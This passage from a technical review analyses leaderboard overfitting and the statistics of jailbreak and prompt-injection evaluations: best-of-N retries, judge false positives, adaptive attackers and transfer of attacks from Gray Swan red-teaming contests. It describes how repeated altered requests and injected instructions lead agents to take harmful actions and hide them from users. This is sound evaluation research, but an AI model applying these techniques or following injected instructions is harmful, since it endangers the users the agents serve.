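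A fall of seven places is weak evidence by itself. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many entries have nearly equal scores, a little noise can reorder them without any overfitting. Better evidence in this contest comes from the cutoff each entry had to set for how strictly to select collisions. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin plotted the scores that the top teams would have received at different cutoffs. The public leader's curve had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data. The eventual winner's curve was relatively flat, and he credited his edge to careful cross-validation, testing choices on held-out parts of the training data instead of on the leaderboard.

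The evidence from MS MARCO, a Microsoft benchmark for search engines, is harder to interpret. The organizers added 45 queries that did not count toward the public score, which was based on 5,793 other queries (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021, *MS MARCO*). The top public entry ranked third or fourth on the extra queries, depending on the metric. When the organizers used more thorough relevance labels from professional assessors, it ranked fifth or sixth.

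Craswell and colleagues had also drawn 1,000 random resamples of the public queries, and the same entry came first in 91.2% of them. This shows that its lead did not depend on a handful of queries but can't rule out overfitting, because entrants had already received scores on all the public queries.

Overfitting is still not the most likely explanation. Each group could submit only two entries a month, and the group in first place had submitted two in total, compared with 12 for the most active group. Its entry also stayed in the top five or six of about forty. Some rivals may instead have benefited from training on similar labels from the year before, and 45 queries is a very small sample. However, Craswell and colleagues worry that groups can overfit collectively. If each group copies whatever has scored well for others, even a newcomer's first entry draws on a lot of earlier feedback.

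More recent contests with small tests have produced larger gaps. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a contest for AI agents in which four notable entries tied for the highest public score, 72.7. On the private scenarios, one lost 9 points and the other three lost 18. Another entry rose 18 points, from 45.5 to 63.6. These scores are all multiples of one eleventh, so 18 points corresponds to two scenarios out of eleven. With so few scenarios, luck could easily produce gaps of this size. The three equal drops are also not independent evidence, because all the entries faced the same scenarios.

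*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one competitor's results from a Kaggle contest on reasoning puzzles. The competitor's best entry on the private test scored 86.0% there and 84.4% on the public test. A reference model scored 83.2% on the private test and 85.6% on the public test. Anyone choosing between the two by public score would have picked the reference model, which did worse on the private test, although its private score was only 2.4 points below its public score.

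### Chatbot Arena and the choice of what to publish

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, has no fixed test. Users enter any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best, which creates a risk of overfitting even though the lack of a fixed test ought to make it difficult. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

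Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much a company could gain by choosing which score to publish. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a company allowed to hide the lower score would have ranked above those four models without improving its own. If these were 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage from testing different versions, but they report conflicting figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

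Only part of the advantage is luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that difference may be real. A company that picks the version users actually prefer has improved its product. Scoring the chosen version again with fresh votes would remove the part of the advantage that came from luck.

Companies can also train on the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data coming from the Arena. On 500 Arena prompts set aside for testing, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9%. The model had become better at the kinds of prompts Arena users send, including ones it hadn't trained on, so this is not adaptive overfitting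 in the strict sense. But a leaderboard with no adaptivity gap can still be a poor guide to how well a model will suit a buyer's own uses.

### Why so little overfitting?

Most entries in a competition make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

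This matters because a test that happens to be easy for one model is then also easy for the others. Take two entries f and g, fixed in advance, that agree in this sense with probability η. Only the items on which they disagree can make one luckier than the other, so the difference between their gaps has a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{n}}$$

On ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies is 0.17 points if they agree on 85% of images and 0.28 points if they agree on 62%. Picking the top scorer from many similar models therefore inflates the score less. The usual union bound doesn't account for similarity. It guarantees that 257,397 models, fixed in advance, will all have test scores within one point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

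Mania and colleagues extend the argument to entrants who adapt, but this version requires similarity among all the models that someone might have submitted after any possible sequence of scores, which nobody can observe. They checked one kind of automated search, in which a program tries out neural network designs. Twenty randomly selected designs from the search agreed on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas models with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would agree on about 94%. So automated search doesn't necessarily produce the varied entries that make overfitting more likely.

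Real analysts may also make poor use of old scores. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, represent everything an analyst remembers after t rounds as a state $h_t$, which each new score $a_t$ updates through a rule $h_{t+1}=\psi_t(h_t,a_t)$. An analyst with a recency bias satisfies

$$\|\psi_t(h,a)-\psi_t(h',a)\|\le\lambda\|h-h'\|,\qquad \lambda<1$$

Suppose two such analysts start with different memories and then see the same scores. The difference between them shrinks by at least a factor of λ each round. Since Zrnic and Hardt assume that memory has limited precision, old scores eventually leave no trace, and only a limited number of recent ones can affect the next entry. For k rounds with one score each, the error is then of order

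$$\sqrt{\frac{K(\lambda)\log k}{n}},\qquad K(\lambda)\approx\frac{\ln(1/(1-\lambda))}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. K is about 1 when λ is 0.5, 22 when it is 0.9, and 458 when it is 0.99. Someone with a short memory can't carry out a long boosting attack, because the final vote needs the earliest scores as much as the latest. Zrnic and Hardt prove a related result for analysts who give most weight to their early results. These are theorems about idealized analysts and particular ways of answering their queries. Zrnic and Hardt didn't measure how actual contestants behave, and a contestant who keeps a spreadsheet of every score may have a very good memory.

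A third reason is that people often ignore a new score unless it clearly beats their previous best. If they react only to improvements of at least one percentage point, they can react at most 100 times, however often they submit. That leaves far fewer possible final entries than the $(n+1)^k$ in the worst-case argument. Blum and Hardt based their Ladder algorithm on this idea and tried it on data from a Kaggle contest.

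*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) shows how small leaderboard gains can mislead an entrant. The public test in this medical imaging contest had only 103 frames, but the leaderboard reported scores to five decimal places. For the one entry examined, changes that moved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to hold up on the private test. A change of 0.003 had only a 60–70% chance of being in the right direction.

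These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect that several of them are true at once and that having many classes also protects against overfitting. Recht and colleagues found little in their own data to favor one explanation over another.

### Does the reassurance carry over to adversarial benchmarks?

The most obvious difference is size. The table gives the 95% margin of error for a single entry scoring 50%. It also gives the gain a boosting attack would get from 100 scores if every item were a yes-or-no question with a random answer.

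| Test | Items | Margin (points) | Boosting gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle voting contest, public part | 249,344 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| HarmBench test behaviors | 410 | 4.8 | 11.0 |
| MLCommons jailbreak requests | 264 | 6.0 | 13.6 |
| Smallest public test among the Kaggle outliers | 90 | 10.3 | 22.4 |

Image leaderboards such as RobustBench, which uses CIFAR-10, meet the suggested minimum of 10,000 test items, but most language model benchmarks fall far short of it. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably set aside competitions with tiny test sets when they asked whether typical competitions overfit, but those competitions most resemble a jailbreak benchmark. Although the test sizes in the table are known, the claim that smaller tests lead to more adaptive overfitting in practice still rests mainly on theory. Small tests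 are also noisy, and the contests with large gaps don't show whether overfitting or noise caused them.

Even small test sets can be used heavily. By 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). They acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

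Incentives also differ. Kaggle awards prizes by private ranking, so contestants have a reason to distrust small public gains. Many robustness leaderboards have no private ranking, and entrants advertise the same score they tune to. The private testing on Chatbot Arena suggests that companies respond to this incentive. But researchers working on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also published the scores they had tuned to, and Recht and colleagues still found no diminishing returns. None of these studies compared the same test under both kinds of incentive, so the effect of incentives remains debatable.

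Overfitting by automated search has been measured, though not on adversarial benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines AI systems that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. It used private tests to rescore the results of 30 runs on ten programming contest problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private test, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of system. Together with the similar network designs that Mania and colleagues found, this suggests that automation is risky on some tests and fairly harmless on others, but these results don't show which kind of test a jailbreak benchmark is.

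Changes in the test items or the judge may distort scores more than repeated queries do. In the Kaggle data, a non-random split caused the largest gap, and on ImageNet a different rule for choosing images shifted average accuracy by 14 points. Harmful goals have no natural source comparable to a photo website, so it is even less clear what would count as a fresh sample. Competitions with fixed correct answers also provide no evidence about entrants who learn to exploit a flawed judge.

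The biggest gap in the evidence is about feedback on individual test items. Kaggle contestants saw one score for the whole public test set, whereas attackers on many benchmarks learn whether they succeeded on each goal. Researchers using the image benchmarks were closer to the attackers' position, because they had the test labels and could have checked every image, but they were looking for one classifier that worked on all the images. An attacker can work on a single goal until an attack succeeds, then move on to the next. The Kaggle and ImageNet results don't show how well the resulting collection of attacks would work on new goals.

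## When an attacker tries many times, how much of the rise in success is real?

An attacker who can retry will reach more goals, but some of the measured increase can be error, because the judge gets more chances to make a mistake and attackers tend to keep attacks that succeeded only by luck.

### Success within k attempts

Suppose an attack reaches a certain goal with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The attack fails on one try with probability 1 − p, and on all k tries with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of reaching the goal at least once is therefore

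$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 tries and 98% after 392. A benchmark has many goals, each with its own probability $p_i$, and success within k attempts is the average over all n of them:

$$\text{ASR}_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For a single try, this is the average of the $p_i$. For more tries, it also depends on how much the $p_i$ differ. In each row of this table, the attack succeeds on 20% of single tries, averaged over all the goals.

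| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every goal | 20% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% on half the goals, 0% on the rest | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 96% on a fifth of the goals, 1% on the rest | 20% | 28% | 52% | 98% |
| 100% on a fifth of the goals, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For a given average one-try success rate, retries help most when every goal is equally hard. An attack that already reaches a goal 96% of the time gains almost nothing from another try. With enough tries, the success rate depends only on how many goals have any chance of success. Goals with a 1% chance add little to the one-try rate, but after 392 tries at each, the attacker will have reached nearly all of them.

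The number of tries can therefore reverse a ranking. If each try against target A has a 1% chance of success on every goal, while tries against target B always succeed on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, A looks 20 times safer on a single try. After 392 tries per goal, the attacker has reached 98% of the goals on A and still only 20% on B.

### Comparing one try with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack far more tries than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported that their attack reached 89% of goals on a Llama 2 chat model, while an established attack reached 31%. But their attack produced 392 responses per goal, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the established attack got one response. With 392 tries per goal, an attack with a 1% chance of success per response would reach 98% of goals, so the two figures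 can't show which attack is better. The established attack had gone through 500 candidate versions before arriving at its final one, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted a success on any of 392 of those.

Huang and colleagues used 49 generation settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, and concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of that study to see how much the extra tries mattered, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the larger of two chat models, the one-try attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while success within 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

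More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, so the average barely moved while the number of requests that would eventually succeed went up. On the smaller model, one-try ASR rose more clearly, so the settings themselves seem to have mattered there.

Many studies also give the attack several tries and the baseline only one. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each given about 50 tries, with plain requests sent only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries too, using the smaller Llama 2 chat model with its sampling set to be very random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The strongest published jailbreak had reached 88%, with a margin of error of 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point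 gap is weak evidence that the jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request.

This doesn't show that jailbreaks in general are no better than asking repeatedly. Many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, so a model that answers them on the tenth try hasn't necessarily failed. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly violated the policy it was meant to violate.

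Plain repetition also did much worse in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which tested an attack that resubmits slightly altered versions of a request until one works. With 500 tries for each method, the altered requests achieved 3.5 to 22 times as many of the attacker's goals as repeating the request unchanged, on three leading models of the time. Any new attack should have to beat plain repetition, and some attacks do beat it.

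### What happens after thousands of tries

Hughes and colleagues attacked models with altered versions of 159 HarmBench requests, trying up to 10,000 versions of each. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was tried once, unaltered, and with 41% within 100 altered tries. These numbers are more trustworthy than most because the researchers read every response that their automatic judge had flagged.

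They also found that success grew in a fairly regular way, close to

$$-\log(\text{ASR}_k)=a\,k^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Using only the first 1,000 tries, this curve predicted text results at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although it tended to guess too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates.

A power law like this is surprising, because the chance of still having failed on any one goal falls exponentially with the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power law to differences in difficulty between goals. Attacks succeed on the easy goals early and the remaining goals are harder, so overall progress slows. If enough goals have very small chances of success, the average across goals follows a power law even though no single goal does.

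Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances of success across goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k, this gives

$$\text{ASR}_k\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

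where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many goals have a chance close to zero, so retries pay off slowly. If someone has already measured success within n tries, the forecast for k tries simplifies to

$$\text{ASR}_k\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac nk\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 tries is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.398, or about 80%. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict success within 1,000 tries, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

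Forecasts for many more tries are less reliable. A Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the formula always predicts 100% success with enough tries. Data from 100 tries can't confirm this, because a goal with a 0.1% chance per try would show no successes 90% of the time and would then look the same as an impossible one. The probabilities are also based on what the judge counts as success, so the forecast extrapolates the judge's mistakes along with the real successes.

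*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the growth changes from a power law to exponential after enough tries. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this change to the small number of goals in the datasets. After many tries, only the few hardest goals on a finite list remain, and the chance of still failing on each of them falls exponentially, as it does for any single goal.

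### Judge errors add up

If a target never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its answers, the measured ASR with one try per goal is 0.5%. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the measured success rate rises to $1-0.995^{100}$, or 39%, within 100 tries and to 99% within 1,000.

The same thing happens with targets that do sometimes give in. If the true chance of success per try is p, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula gives the chance r that the judge flags a try, based on its true-positive and false-positive rates:

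$$r=\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

The measured chance of success within k tries is then $1-(1-r)^k$. If p is 0.1% and the judge catches 90% of real successes, the true chance of success within 100 tries is 9.5%, but the measured chance is 45%. The perfectly safe target scored 39%, so the judge's errors make the gap between the two targets look smaller than it is.

The share of flagged answers that are really harmful is

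$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

which also appears in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper about using an imperfect checker to choose among a model's answers. In the example, only 15% of the flags are real. On a goal with p = 20%, the same judge's flags would be real 98% of the time.

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula, so more tries never make a flag more reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point about models that resample code until it passes a set of tests. On a list of goals, later flags will usually be less reliable than earlier ones, since the remaining goals have low p.

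*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The answers came from five attacks on four openly available models. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The paper prints the percentages the other way around, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common, which supports the counts. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest measured attack success rate (ASR), but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

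Multiplying like this is only a rough correction because it assumes each success rests on a single flagged answer. If 22% of flagged answers are real successes and the judge's mistakes are independent, a goal with five flagged answers has a 71% chance of including at least one real success. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

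The paper's title refers to the accuracy of four other judges on these answers, which was only slightly better than chance. That result is easy to overstate because people had labeled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right. It still applies when an attacker tries many times, because the score then depends on the few answers out of thousands that one judge flags.

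A second judge can catch many of these errors if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the second judge in the 39% example also had a 0.5% false-positive rate and its errors were independent. After 100 tries, both judges would have accepted the same failed attempt in 0.25% of cases. If the second judge accepted half of the first judge's mistakes, the figure would be 22%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges do share mistakes. For several goals, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. When all the other judges misjudged an answer, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time.

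Asking the same judge many times and taking a majority vote can even make its verdicts worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which the judge accepts most wrong answers, each more than half the time. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many checks accepts 60%, because the vote almost always accepts an answer that a single check usually accepts. The share of accepted answers that are correct then falls from 56% to 50%.

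Human review avoids most of this but can underestimate the success rate. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a goal once a response was flagged. If they then rejected that response, the goal counted as a failure even though many tries remained. They think this explains why success seemed to level off on some models. An attack should resume after a rejected flag if it has tries left.

### Lucky attacks

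Suppose an attacker has 50 attacks, each with a true success rate of 30%. The attacker tests each one ten times and reports the best result. On average, the winning attack will appear to succeed 64% of the time, because at least one of the 50 will probably succeed more often than usual by chance. On fresh runs, it will again average 30%.

Defenders who fix their entries in advance and report the best face the same problem, with test items taking the place of runs. For m attacks with r runs each, the expected inflation is at most

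$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2r}}$$

which is 44 points here, compared with the actual 34. More runs per attack help. With 100 runs each, the best of the 50 would appear to succeed about 41% of the time.

In practice some attacks really are better than others, so the winner is usually both better than average and lucky. A Beta distribution offers a simple way to estimate how much of its lead is luck. Suppose the attacks' true success rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, which gives α = 3 and β = 7. The standard updating rule, which Feng and colleagues also use, adds an attack's successes to α and its failures to β. An attack that succeeded in seven of ten runs should then succeed in (3 + 7)/(10 + 10), or 50%, of fresh runs, which means half of its apparent 40-point lead over the average attack was luck.

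In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against another copy of the model. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked fairly often. One run isn't enough to reliably tell the two groups apart. They then asked the model to improve its attacks by comparing successful and unsuccessful examples. It improved them more when the examples came with success rates over 50 runs than with the result of a single run.

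Hughes and colleagues reran each successful prompt 100 times to measure how reliably an attacker could reuse it. On average, text prompts worked again about 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. For text, the average ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This means the prompts are unreliable, not that 70% of the successes were false. The search wasn't pure luck, because many of the saved prompts worked much better than plain requests. Claude complied with the saved prompts 46% of the time and with plain requests only 0.6% of the time.

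A careful test needs both fresh runs and a second judge because they catch different errors. Rerunning a prompt may not expose a judge's mistake, since the target may well produce text that fools the judge every time. A second judge won't reveal that a prompt got a harmful answer by luck, because it will confirm that the answer is harmful. The rerun also has to match the claim. Rerunning a single prompt tests whether that prompt is reliable, but checking a figure for success within 1,000 tries requires repeating the whole search of 1,000 tries.

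### Attackers who learn between tries

So far each try has been independent, but a capable attacker reads the refusals and changes approach. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this, with 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks another model that is doing an office task, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

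Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles altogether. The table gives the share of battles that the attacker had won by each round.

| Defender | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

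In a one-round test, these models would have looked almost perfectly safe. Success rates were still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped only to save computing costs.

Independent retries probably can't explain the increase. Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles in the first round. If every later round had the same chance of success, they would have won at most 4.7% of battles by round 15, but they won 11.4%. Three wins are too few to estimate the first-round rate precisely, so Jain and colleagues' direct test is better evidence. On three scenarios, with the same number of tries, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and none of 36 when they couldn't.

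Most of this advantage should carry over to real attacks, since a live attacker can also read refusals. But the benchmark's attackers also received feedback from the scoring check, which a live attacker wouldn't have, and the experiment doesn't show how much that feedback helped.

In another experiment, attackers given identical instructions won 57% of battles against a defender that started fresh each round and 31% against one that remembered the conversation. If a company's system can recognize a persistent attacker, its benchmark score may therefore considerably understate its safety.

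Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles three times against each model. The inputs worked again in 67% of replays on the original target, but in only 12% on the other two models. Transfer between models depended heavily on direction. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while inputs that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

The benchmark judges attacks by fixed rules, so its errors aren't random, but the results still depend on the choice of rule. A broader rule that searches the defender's entire output for forbidden information counts 152 successes instead of 108. It also changes the order of the models, since Claude's losses rise from 25 to 48 and GPT-5.4's only from 30 to 34. Some of the additional cases are harmless, because the defender was just repeating something the attacker had supplied.

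### Which number of tries should count?

Feng and colleagues argue that success within many tries measures risk more faithfully, because real attackers can automate their attempts and need only one to work. Hughes and colleagues spent only about $9 on an attack that made 100 tries per request and reached half of their goals on GPT-4o.

Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing success rates based on different numbers of tries, though not to allowing many tries. They liken it to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Success also has to be counted the same way. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack reaches, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If ten attacks each reach a different tenth of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%. If researchers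 also choose the best attack on the same goals they use to report its success rate, some of that rate is luck.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but they also had three times as many battles, as Jain and colleagues point out. None of the successful inputs were duplicates, so the best attacker would be expected to find about three times as many if it had the same budget as all three. The counts therefore don't show that using several attackers finds more successful inputs than giving the whole budget to the best one, though using several may still be worthwhile if they expose different weaknesses.

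The two positions are compatible, and Feng and colleagues' own results support the demand for matching budgets. In their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Which attack is stronger depends on the number of tries, so even a reader convinced that attackers persist needs to know how many tries a success rate is based on.

The harder disagreement is over how many tries to assume. An attacker who has downloaded an open model can try as often as their computer allows, while a company can block an account after a few suspicious requests. A success rate for 10,000 tries describes the risk for the open model well but may greatly overstate the risk for the company.

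Attackers also have to recognize which tries succeeded. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of tries in their coding experiments was often below ten, because further tries produced too many false successes. An attacker who wants technical instructions but can't tell correct ones from plausible nonsense has the same problem, though one who wants a password can check it by trying it.

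## Do attacks found in public red-teaming contests work elsewhere?

Attacks from public contests often work on other models, but mainly on weaker ones. In two large contests, attacks that beat a robust model usually beat less robust models too, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. There is less evidence on whether attacks work for new goals, because neither contest held goals back for a final test.

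Both contests targeted AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor. An attacker can talk to an agent directly or use an indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

### The two contests

The security company Gray Swan ran both contests on its public platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios with one harmful goal each. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model, according to Gray Swan. Attackers achieved every goal at least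 once against every model.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall results exclude four of the Arena's 41 scenarios, which came from a pilot round. Contestants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 remaining scenarios, and against Opus in 13 of them.

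In most Arena scenarios, an attacker had to get the agent to take a harmful action and keep its final reply from giving the user any hint of this. A program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed in about 53% of those. For Opus, the reply passed in only 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's failure rate is therefore about 8 times that of Opus if the harmful action is enough, and 17 times if the attack must also stay hidden.

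### Rerunning the winning attacks

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from the successful attacks in their contest. They filtered these attacks with a stricter AI judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and goal, 4,700 in total. They tried the attacks on 19 models. With one query per goal, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of goals, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded on nearly all goals for most models, and with 100 queries, they succeeded on many of the remaining goals.

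The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the two of the 19 models that had not been in the contest. This is good evidence that contestants had found more than quirks of their original targets. The evidence would be stronger if the new models were less closely related to those in the contest, which included earlier Gemini models and OpenAI's o3-mini. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

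The high success rates also depend on how the researchers chose the attacks. Only 3.4% of attempts in the contest succeeded, and the benchmark excludes the failed attempts. The success rate within ten queries can also be near 100% even if most of the selected attacks fail. If 30% of the attacks listed for a goal work on a model, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten chosen at random will work.

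For the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They reran these on all 13 contest models and two others, using fewer attacks on models that can't process images. The table shows some of the results, grouped by the model each attack originally beat.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
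|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The percentages in the first row come from only 44 attacks, so each has a margin of error of 12 to 15 points even if the attacks are independent. They probably aren't, since several attacks can share a scenario or an author.

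Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model they had originally worked on, as one would expect of attacks selected for having worked once. For Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Only 0.5% of all attempts on Opus had succeeded, so if those successes had been pure luck, about 0.5% of them would have worked again. Most of the successful attacks on Opus must therefore have had a good chance of working, at least by the standards of the same judges.

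The rerun rate is also the right baseline for transfer. An attack that works half the time on its own target has lost no effectiveness if it works half the time on another. By that standard, the attacks on Opus lost little or no effectiveness when Dziemian and colleagues tried them on other models.

Averages over the whole benchmark are harder to interpret because they include attacks that had already beaten the same model in the contest. Opus failed on 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks (about 67), but at least 22 of those had already beaten it in the contest. Without them, its failure rate would be at most 1.7%.

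The mix of attacks matters even more. The set includes 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 found on Opus, so attacks on weak models dominate the average. Based on the published figures, Opus's failure rate would be roughly 6% if every source model had equal weight. Opus can therefore score below 2% or around 6%, depending on which attacks the researchers include and how they weight them.

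### Why do attacks on robust models transfer better?

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks that robust models resist. This may be right, but a simpler explanation, that attacks just differ in strength, fits the main pattern equally well. In that case, only strong attacks would beat a robust model, and they would beat weaker models too.

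An attack's strength doesn't fully explain whether it works on other models. If it did, only the target's robustness would matter, not its developer. But Zou and colleagues found similarities between models from the same developer, which suggests that attacks also differ in which kinds of models they suit.

Some of the advantage may come from the goals. The Opus group includes only attacks on goals where someone beat Opus, which contestants managed on about a third of the goals, probably the easier ones. If every attack worked 70% of the time on those goals and 20% of the time on the others, regardless of which model it was designed for, attacks on Opus would transfer 70% of the time. Attacks on a model that had failed on every goal would transfer only about 38% of the time, even though the attacks were no worse.

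Easy goals can't explain why attacks on weak models fail against Opus. If the 276 attacks on Qwen were spread evenly over the goals, nearly 100 of them had a goal that some other attack had achieved against Opus. Almost none of them worked on Opus.

Researchers would need to compare attacks from different source models on the same goals to find out how much the goals contribute to the 44–81% figure. The direction of transfer is well supported because it appeared independently in both contests, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

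### Signs of fitting to one target

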